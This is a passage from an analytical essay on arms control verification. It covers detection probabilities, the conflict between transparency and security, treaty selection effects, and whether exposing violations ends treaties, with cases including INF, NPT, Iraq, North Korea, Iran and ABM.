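Legal protection for satellites follows the same divide. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral agreements. These counts slightly overstate the divide, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 test ban also protect national technical means, and both have many members. It still makes sense that the two countries with the best satellites wrote most of the rules about them.

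International bodies use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. Much of this monitoring is done by IAEA cameras and seals inside nuclear plants, which require access to the site just as inspections do. International bodies also handle 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. These figures describe what treaties provide for, not what anyone has done or found.

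### How much verification is "adequate"?

Since no combination of satellites and inspectors catches every violation, governments have to decide how much verification is enough. The usual American standard since the 1970s has been that verification should reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting such a violation in time.

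Part of this standard is arithmetic. Suppose a violation becomes dangerous after *T* years, the other side needs *R* years to respond, and the yearly detection probability is *d*. The chance of finding out in time is

1 − (1 − *d*)^(*T* − *R*)

If *d* is 40% and *T* is five years, a country that needs three years to respond has a 64% chance of finding out in time. If it needs only one year, the chance is 87%. A country that keeps the means to respond quickly can therefore accept weaker monitoring.

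Someone still has to decide what is dangerous and whether 64% is enough. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that this decision is political. Her evidence includes the long argument over decoupling, in which both sides drew on real uncertainties. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that a cheater would have suitable rock, could dig a big enough cavity and would leak nothing, and they treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what a cheater would lose if caught.

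She argues that technical evidence narrows the choice but does not determine it. The dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields fits this view, since better measurements removed much of the case against the Soviet Union, but by then both governments wanted a settlement.

Two cases that Podvig and Woolf describe support her more strongly. START barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to be substantially different from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M fitted with several warheads. That could have counted as a militarily significant violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher distinctively and attach a red box to the missile's container so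 that inspectors could tell it from a Topol-M.

The Krasnoyarsk radar could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, but the United States pressed its complaint about the radar for six years. American officials had reason to worry about what the radar implied for Soviet compliance elsewhere, and the accusation also helped the Reagan administration defend a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the 1972 treaty. If military significance had been the only standard, American officials would have contested the missile and dropped the complaint about the radar.

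## Why some agreements have inspection and others do not

When negotiators decide whether to include inspection in a treaty, they consider who might cheat, how anyone would find out and what else the inspectors would see. These factors also affect how many violations occur later, so any difference in compliance between treaties with and without inspection partly reflects them rather than the effect of inspection.

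### Selection in both directions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which several of them had considered building before joining, and it relies on international inspectors. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Its parties may observe one another's seabed activities and arrange joint inspections, but the treaty has no inspectorate. Few governments probably wanted such weapons, because a submarine can carry the same missiles and is harder to find.

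Three review conferences of the Seabed Treaty, the last in 1989, reported no violations, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency's board has found six NPT members in breach. This difference is much more likely to have arisen because governments insisted on inspectors only where they feared cheating than because inspectors encourage it.

Selection can also make inspection look more effective than it is. A government that means to comply loses little by admitting inspectors, while one that plans to cheat has a reason to avoid treaties with inspections or to insist on a treaty without them. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors in principle and joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspections, just as it was expanding its secret programme. If enough governments behave this way, inspected treaties will have fewer violators even if the inspectors achieve nothing.

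The compliance rates for both groups cover only signed treaties, so they leave out many of the hardest cases. For example, the superpowers left underground nuclear tests out of their 1963 treaty. A ban on those tests without inspectors might have had a poor record and lowered the average. A forecaster who applies these rates to a new treaty on a hard subject will probably be too optimistic.

Nobody has measured how strong these effects are across all treaties. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements to see whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification.

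### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a single explanation for why some treaties have inspectors, some do not and others are never made. In its model, one state can secretly try to build a weapon while another watches for signs of it. The second state can respond by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking. A deal would spare both states the burdens of arming and conflict, but the first state might cheat.

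Suppose that in each period an attempt to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability *d*. Let *B* be how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if others caught and punished it, and let *S* be the total benefit of the deal to both sides, all of which could go to the first state as a reward for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will comply if

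λ*B* − *k* ≤ [λ + *d*(1 − λ)]*S*

The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is the reward the state expects to lose if it cheats, either because it succeeds and everyone learns it has the weapon or because it fails and gets caught.

If *B* is 40, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and λ is 10%, the detection probability must be at least 22%. If the state can build the weapon faster, so that λ is 20%, the minimum rises to 63%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

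There is also a maximum level of access that a state will accept. Inspectors at a military base may learn how to attack it, and they may see weapons that the treaty does not cover. Above the maximum, the inspecting state would gain more by using this information than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses. If the maximum gives a detection probability of 50%, the two states can agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

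| Can the other side detect cheating well enough on its own? | Would enough access be safe? | Predicted result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Treaty without inspectors | Battleship limits of 1922 |
| No | Yes | Treaty with inspectors | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| No | No | No treaty | Limits on air forces between the world wars |

In the model, states fail to agree because giving inspectors access also reveals information beyond the forbidden activity. If inspectors could see only that activity, two states could always find a level of access that both would accept, however much one of them wanted the weapon.

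If the model is right, states sign treaties without inspectors mainly where they can already detect cheating well enough. Those treaties should have good compliance records, but this would not mean that inspectors are unnecessary elsewhere.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without a deal in their model keeps inspectors out even when everyone already knows that it is arming, because it wants to protect its position in a possible war. Its refusal therefore does not show that it has a secret weapons programme, though people often make that inference.

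### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is their example of how serious that mistake can be. After the Gulf War, the United States had good reason to want intrusive inspections, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the war and still had the scientists to restart it.

But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on work by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him.

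Captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting Saddam.

The evidence that fear of espionage shaped Iraq's behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it caused the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that, without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent monitoring. Some American officials also wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

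Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and Iraq had grounds to think that the United Nations teams were passing information to a foreign government that wanted to overthrow Iraq's.

### Battleships and bombers between the wars

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore had no inspectors.

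Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told which of the two a factory was making. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1918, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted that it had worked.

Britain refused similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Inspectors would have exposed what the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

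Under the naval treaties, the United States found its own monitoring adequate but missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but say governments considered these marginal. The model predicts only that cheating big enough to matter will be rare, so small violations could still be common.

### Cold War bargaining

A 1951 CIA report on disarmament noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, negotiators later looked for checks that would show significant cheating without making either side feel less secure.

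The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best test because the weapons stayed much the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

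In the second round, from 1985, the United States proposed access to a single missile factory and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger. Memoirs and records from the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, show that they came to think the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987.

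Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985, and he wanted better relations with the United States for many other reasons. A leader who already wants a treaty may decide that the risks of inspection are tolerable, rather than wanting the treaty because the risks are tolerable. The new sensor is better evidence for the theory because negotiators designed it to reduce what inspectors would learn.

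Governments may also use verification as an excuse to reject agreements they oppose. Krass's study for SIPRI found genuine concerns about verification in most arms control proposals, but it also describes a proposed ban for which some analysts had made a strong case that verification was possible. Their work added to the suspicion that people who called the ban unverifiable simply opposed an agreement. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using internal documents, such as British cabinet papers and CIA reports, in which officials had less reason to pretend.

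They add that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that a conflict between transparency and security caused that spending. The three cases also can't show how often that conflict prevents a treaty, because they were chosen for variety.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

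Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested the idea on a much larger set of cases in *Dual Use Deception*. They tried to list every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one, and found 24. They counted some more than once because the technology changed so much over time, for a total of 29 cases.

Vaynman and Volpe's "Dual Use Deception" classifies each case in two ways. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between the two. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors are more necessary when distinguishability is low, but they are more dangerous to admit when integration is high, because they will see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

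| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Both produced agreements. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many produced agreements, and eight of those had no cooperative monitoring. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some produced agreements, with narrow rules or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology. Almost none produced agreements. |

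Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspectors. By the late 1970s satellites had many more military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

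The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified without inspections, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

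Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry and from most of the armed forces. When West Germany negotiated over NPT inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any risk to non-nuclear military secrets. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

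A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on a similar limit in the SALT I talks eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe disagree, though Vaynman worked on both studies, and argue that the missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from similar pads, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. An American intelligence estimate from 1971 supports this account, but satellites had also improved by then, and both changes probably helped.

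The BWC is the only agreement in the hardest group. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as an exception that supports their theory, since it never solved its verification problem. That reply is a little too convenient, because it lets them count a treaty as support for a theory that predicted none. Still, the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) differ in more than whether they have inspectors, so the difference in their violation rates cannot be put down to inspection alone. Few military units ever handled chemical weapons, so CWC inspectors were unlikely to see many other military secrets, although chemical companies still pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets.

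Vaynman and Volpe used a written codebook, but they knew which talks had failed, and this could influence judgements such as whether drones have "many uses". However, they left out components such as microprocessors, and they point out that including these would have made their theory look stronger, because most components are widely used and hard to distinguish, and no agreement limits them.

### Signing with a partner one doubts

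Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the timing of a treaty between two countries often depends on political upheaval in one of them. Technology cannot explain why they sign in one year and not in another. She catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests can make other governments less sure of what a country will do. Vaynman describes two ways this uncertainty leads to a treaty. In what she calls "hedging", states that trusted each other enough to manage without a written agreement now want some protection, so they sign one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. In "risking", states that expected each other to cheat now see some chance that cooperation would work, so they take a risk on it, but only with heavy monitoring.

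The INF Treaty followed the second path. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to keep to limits on their weapons. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

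Upheaval is common and treaties are rare, so a forecaster can use her argument to judge when a deal becomes more likely, but not to predict that one will follow. The argument is more useful for interpreting compliance rates. In her account, uncertainty weakens a government's earlier belief without reversing it. A government that signs a heavily monitored treaty still thinks its partner will probably be tempted to cheat, while one that signs a lightly monitored treaty still thinks its partner probably won't be.

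If those beliefs are roughly accurate, heavily monitored treaties start with more parties that are tempted to cheat. Suppose 60% of their parties are tempted, compared with 30% of the parties to lightly monitored treaties. Tempted parties would then have to cheat half as often under heavy monitoring as under light monitoring for the two groups of treaties to have the same overall rate of cheating.

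### Reddie's dataset

Andrew Reddie's 2019 dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, tested whether the design of arms control agreements affects compliance. He built the Arms Control Design Dataset and examined four features: the type of agreement, its membership, its verification and whether it had an expiry date. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) reports that Reddie divided verification into information exchanges, on-site inspections and challenge inspections.

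Reddie, as quoted by Budlong, found that agreements with no verification are at "substantial risk of non-compliance", and that the strictest ones, which include challenge inspections, "also share this risk". Budlong, whose own thesis linked a lack of verification to longer-lasting agreements, takes this as a sign that the ideal amount of verification may be somewhere in the middle.

The same pattern could appear even if more verification always reduced cheating. In this invented example, each step up in strictness halves cheating among tempted parties. But the strictest treaties have twice as many tempted parties and also detect more of the cheating.

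| Verification | Tempted parties | Share of tempted parties that cheat | True violation rate | Detection probability | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 16% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Routine inspections | 20% | 40% | 8% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Challenge inspections as well | 40% | 20% | 8% | 80% | 6.4% |

Challenge inspections halve the cheating among parties that might cheat, although judging by the recorded rates alone, they appear to undo the benefit of routine inspections.

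The pattern in this example requires both selection and uneven detection. If detection were 50% everywhere, the recorded rates would be 8%, 4% and 4%. If every treaty had the same share of tempted parties, the recorded rates would be 6.4%, 4% and 3.2%. A negotiator who read the original figures as proof that strict inspection backfires would give up the most effective option.

The example shows only that this explanation is possible, and part of it may be wrong. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC, so the right to request one may not raise detection much. Strict treaties also contain more rules to break, as the New START dispute showed, and this alone would raise their recorded violations.

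The number of members could matter too. Chennery and colleagues found that challenge inspections are concentrated in agreements with many members and an international body. If a researcher counts an agreement as breached whenever any member breaks it, large agreements will do worse. But according to Budlong, Reddie found no significant difference in compliance between two-party and larger agreements, which makes this explanation less likely.

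### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bomb

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in a 2016 study of the NPT. Using data with one observation per country per year, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* estimated that the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for states outside the treaty and 1.14% for states inside it. Earlier research was less clear. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

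Matching works only if the researcher can measure what makes countries differ. CSIS distinguishes countries that never wanted the bomb and joined happily from those that wanted it but joined under pressure. The treaty constrains the behaviour of only the second kind. A government that secretly wants the bomb will try to look like the first kind, so the data cannot fully separate them.

Selection could explain the whole gap only if non-members were almost six times as likely to want a bomb as outwardly similar members. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests also suggest that only a large hidden difference between the two groups could reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably reduces proliferation, though perhaps by less than the two percentages imply.

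Even a perfect estimate would not isolate the effect of inspectors, because NPT members also make a legal promise, gain access to civilian nuclear technology and face possible sanctions if they cheat. The study compares membership as a whole with being outside the treaty, so it cannot show how well members would have behaved under the same promise without inspections.

### Treaties in every field

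The broadest evidence comes from a ten-year review that Steven Hoffman led and published with colleagues in 2022. According to his article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 statistical evaluations of treaties. It then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

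In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement to policymakers because it was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in other fields. Enforcement here includes more than punishment by a court. The protocol for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples.

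These results measure whether treaties achieve their aims, not whether states obey them. Every party could comply with a treaty that has no effect because it asks for nothing new, and a treaty could do a lot of good even though several members broke it. The review's poor results outside trade and finance therefore do not imply high violation rates.

These results also do not show that inspection is useless. Inspection finds violations and enforcement punishes them, and a treaty can have either without the other. The review fits the earlier argument that detection deters little if it has no consequences. But governments are as selective about enforcement as they are about inspection, and those that accept automatic penalties may be the ones that already expect to comply.

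## Whether exposing violations shortens a treaty's life

Inspection could shorten a treaty's life even if it improves compliance. An exposed violation gives the other parties a reason or pretext to leave, while a treaty that nobody checks can survive a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) survived a huge Soviet weapons programme, but the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty over one type of missile. These two cases don't settle whether inspection shortens treaties, because American intelligence discovered that missile after the INF Treaty's inspections had ended.

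### How exposure could end a treaty

*The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways publicity can make violations spread. In the "pessimism" mechanism, a state learns that cheating is common and expects less disgrace if it cheats too. In the "threat" mechanism, a state that learns a neighbour or rival is cheating breaks the rules to defend itself.

A government that already wants to leave can also use a breach as an excuse. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. It cited American failure to honour the deal, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements. The United States had indeed abandoned the expensive plant that was supposed to turn its share into reactor fuel. But Russia also made demands unrelated to plutonium, namely that the United States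 lift sanctions and cut its forces in eastern Europe.

A state that violates a treaty sometimes withdraws to escape inspection. Detailed inspection rules can also cause disputes. Budlong cites a 1990 warning that overly complicated verification could lead to disputes over technical violations and so weaken the agreements it was meant to protect.

All of this matters only as often as somebody exposes a violation. Let π be the chance that a serious violation is under way in a given year, *d* the yearly chance of detecting it, and *q* the chance that exposure ends the treaty. If *h* is the yearly chance that the treaty ends for any other reason, the total is roughly

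*h* + *qd*π

The cases in earlier sections suggest that *d* is about 7% without inspectors and 10% for secret work in inspected countries. Suppose π is 20% and half of all exposures end the treaty. Exposure then adds 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk without inspectors and 1 point with them. If inspectors also halve cheating, exposure adds 0.5 points. Inspection therefore shortens a treaty's life in this way only if it raises detection by a larger factor than it reduces cheating. Inspection could also lower *h* by reassuring parties that would otherwise leave on suspicion alone.

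### Violations that Washington kept secret

Carnegie and Carson modelled what a government should do when it discovers a violation. In their model, it should publicise the violation if pressure would make the violator stop, or if other states would not respond by cheating too. Otherwise it should hide what it knows. They then used declassified American documents to examine how the United States had handled other countries' secret nuclear programmes since 1968.

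| What American officials expected | What they did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The programme would continue and others would follow | Hid it | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| The programme would continue but others would not follow | Publicised it | Argentina, Brazil |
| Pressure would probably stop the programme | Publicised it | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Algeria, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 |

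By 1969 American intelligence had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. That summer President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret. By contrast, when the United States discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1975, American officials consulted South Korea's nuclear suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

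All 13 cases fit the model, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had to judge what officials expected and counted privately telling another government as publicity. Four of the five hidden programmes belonged to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at the time, so those programmes did not violate it. The study also shows only that American officials feared cheating would spread, not that they were right, and it doesn't estimate how many states would have followed.

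Secrecy also has a downside in the model. If states know that the United States might hide violations, they may suspect cheating where there is none. An international inspectorate reports to many governments, so it has less freedom to keep a discovery quiet. Violations are therefore more likely to be exposed, but states can also be more confident that there are none when the inspectorate reports none.

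### Does cheating spread?

Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, looked for this effect in data on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. The largest version has 5,662 observations, each covering one country in one year. The outcome was whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme. Kaplow measured the treaty's track record as the change over the previous three years in the number of members with programmes. The fuller models also accounted for wealth, access to nuclear technology, recent wars, and nuclear-armed rivals and allies.

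Each additional violator on this measure roughly doubled the odds that a member had a programme. For most members the odds were so low that doubling them made almost no difference, but for the few high-risk states, going from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the estimated probability of a programme by about 25 percentage points.

Inspection had two opposing effects. Members were less likely to have programmes when more of them had accepted full inspections, but a worsening record made a clear difference only once about a quarter of members had accepted them. Kaplow's explanation is that states learn little from the record of a treaty that nobody checks, so both good and bad news matter more when inspection is strong. *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022), a chapter of a book on the NPT, makes the same argument. Both works use the example of Japan, which has repeatedly considered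 whether to build nuclear weapons.

The evidence is weaker than the 5,662 observations suggest, because only nine countries had a programme while they were members and the main measure of the track record has a single value each year. Kaplow's measure also includes a country's own programme, so a country that starts one automatically worsens the record it is supposedly reacting to. This would produce a correlation even if no state influenced another. Counting only violations outside a country's region removes that problem, and the result held when Kaplow did this.

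Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a state can't react to cheating it doesn't know about. When Kaplow assumed that some members were unaware of a programme for its first five years, the association remained. That lessens the concern about secrecy, but a common cause, such as the spread of nuclear technology in the 1970s, could still have led several states to seek nuclear weapons at once.

The NPT's history also suggests that exposing violations does not always weaken a treaty. Inspectors uncovered much of Iraq's programme in 1991 and caught North Korea in a false declaration the following year. Yet 51 countries joined the treaty during the 1990s, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Kaplow attributes this support to the decade's successes, such as South Africa's disarmament and the end of the Argentine and Brazilian programmes. Exposure may do little damage when members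 see other countries giving up their programmes.

Kaplow studied treaty violations rather than exits, and either can happen without the other. He warns that if cheating spreads far enough, it can leave "zombie institutions" that still exist but no longer restrain anyone.

### Budlong's 29 agreements

Budlong's thesis provides the most direct support for the idea that inspection shortens treaties. It compared 29 arms control agreements, 17 of them without verification, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of features associated with an outcome. Agreements counted as long-lived if they had lasted more than 24 years. Long life was associated with a lack of verification, a nuclear-armed member and a body to settle disputes.

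The 24-year cutoff undermines this result because it sorts agreements by when they started rather than by how well they last. Budlong counted years up to 2021, so no agreement that started in 1997 or later could qualify as long-lived. All seven short-lived agreements started in 1997 or later, and the other 22 started earlier.

None of the 29 counts as having collapsed early. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) and INF treaties are both in the long-lived group, although the United States withdrew from each after about 30 years. Budlong also treated an agreement as still in force if a later one replaced it, so the long-lived group includes the SALT I limits on missiles, which the two sides set for only five years, and START I, which expired after 15 years.

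The unverified agreements were also often easier to keep. Two of them, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are voluntary groups of exporting countries that had lasted 47 and 46 years. Staying in such a group is a much smaller sacrifice than destroying missiles.

Budlong acknowledges most of these problems and suggests using a hazard model instead. The model would estimate an agreement's chance of ending in each year it was in force, and would treat agreements still in force as not yet ended. Until someone fits such a model, the thesis is not evidence that inspection shortens treaties.

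### Outside monitors in European agreements

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) applied the same method to 22 European agreements made since the First World War and scored 13 as successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. The scores depended on how long an agreement lasted, whether the parties still applied it, and whether and why they went to war.

One feature Lippert examined was delegation, meaning how far the parties handed jobs such as monitoring, inspection and settling disputes to an outside body. Splitting the delegation scores at their midpoint gives the following counts.

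| | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More delegation | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Little or no delegation | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Agreements with more delegation succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. If outside monitoring shortened agreements by exposing violations, one would expect those with more delegation to succeed less often. But the sample is small, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

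Delegation is also different from verification. The INF Treaty had unusually strict inspections, but the two parties inspected each other, so Lippert scored it as having no delegation. Several of the successes also had other causes. Germany's defeat and occupation did far more to keep the peace after 1945 than limits on its weapons did.

The one failure with strong delegation was the Minsk agreements, which were meant to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine. European monitors recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations, but the agreements lasted about seven years, until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Lippert blames their failure largely on the rivalry between Russia and the West. Since the monitors reported violations throughout, exposure can't explain why the agreements collapsed when they did.

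### North Korea's exit

North Korea is the clearest case of inspection driving a state out of a treaty. It joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992, several years late. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, which American satellites had photographed.

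North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced it was leaving the treaty. It had been a member for more than six years without inspections and tried to leave within a year of the first ones. The timing strongly suggests exposure mattered, though North Korea also complained about American and South Korean military exercises.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two nuclear power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, and soon stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

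Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty "worked" in this case, because its inspectors exposed the cheating and so made United Nations action and the 1994 deal possible. That is generous, given that North Korea got the bomb. But without inspections, North Korea might have stayed in the treaty longer while making more plutonium, and its longer membership would not have made anyone safer.

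### The Iran nuclear deal

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal even though inspectors were reporting compliance. Under the deal with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted extra inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 but corrected this each time. President Donald Trump's administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

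Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018. Budlong notes that when the United States restored sanctions, experts agreed that Iran had complied. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had stolen from an archive in Tehran, mostly about weapons work before 2003. Exposure therefore played a part, but it came from spies and concerned conduct before the deal. Trump had promised to abandon or renegotiate the agreement long before he saw those documents.

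Iran kept to the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them openly in July 2019. Inspectors reported each step, but Britain, France and Germany hoped to revive the deal and did not restore United Nations sanctions until September 2025.

Iran reduced the inspectors' access as the dispute went on. It ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, partly over undeclared nuclear material from years earlier. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the board's decision probably did not cause it, although Iran accused the agency of enabling it.

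Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. By November inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. They could no longer verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

### The ABM withdrawal

The ABM Treaty of 1972 stayed in force for 18 years after the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating it with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow eventually agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty later ended for reasons other than a violation.

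In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Like most arms control treaties, it let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", so the United States did not have to allege a breach. In its statement, which *The Irreversibility Paradox* reproduces, the United States cited other states and groups that were acquiring weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. It wanted missile defences that the treaty banned, and would have wanted them whether or not Russia complied.

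*The Irreversibility Paradox* concludes that agreements last longer when they are flexible, for example through exit clauses or end dates. Its six cases don't really show this, since the BWC and the INF Treaty have much the same exit clause, yet only the BWC survives. The ABM case better fits its other conclusion, that politics largely determines whether states stay.

Putting these cases beside the two at the start of this section shows how seldom inspectors set off an exit.

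| Agreement | Who exposed a violation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (North Korea) | Inspectors in 1992; American intelligence in 2002 | North Korea left in 2003; the treaty continued |
| Iran deal | Inspectors, from 2019 | The United States had already left; the European parties stayed until 2025 |
| ABM Treaty | American satellites | The Soviet Union gave way; the United States left years later for another reason |
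| INF Treaty | American intelligence | The United States left in 2019 |
| BWC | Defectors | The treaty is still in force |

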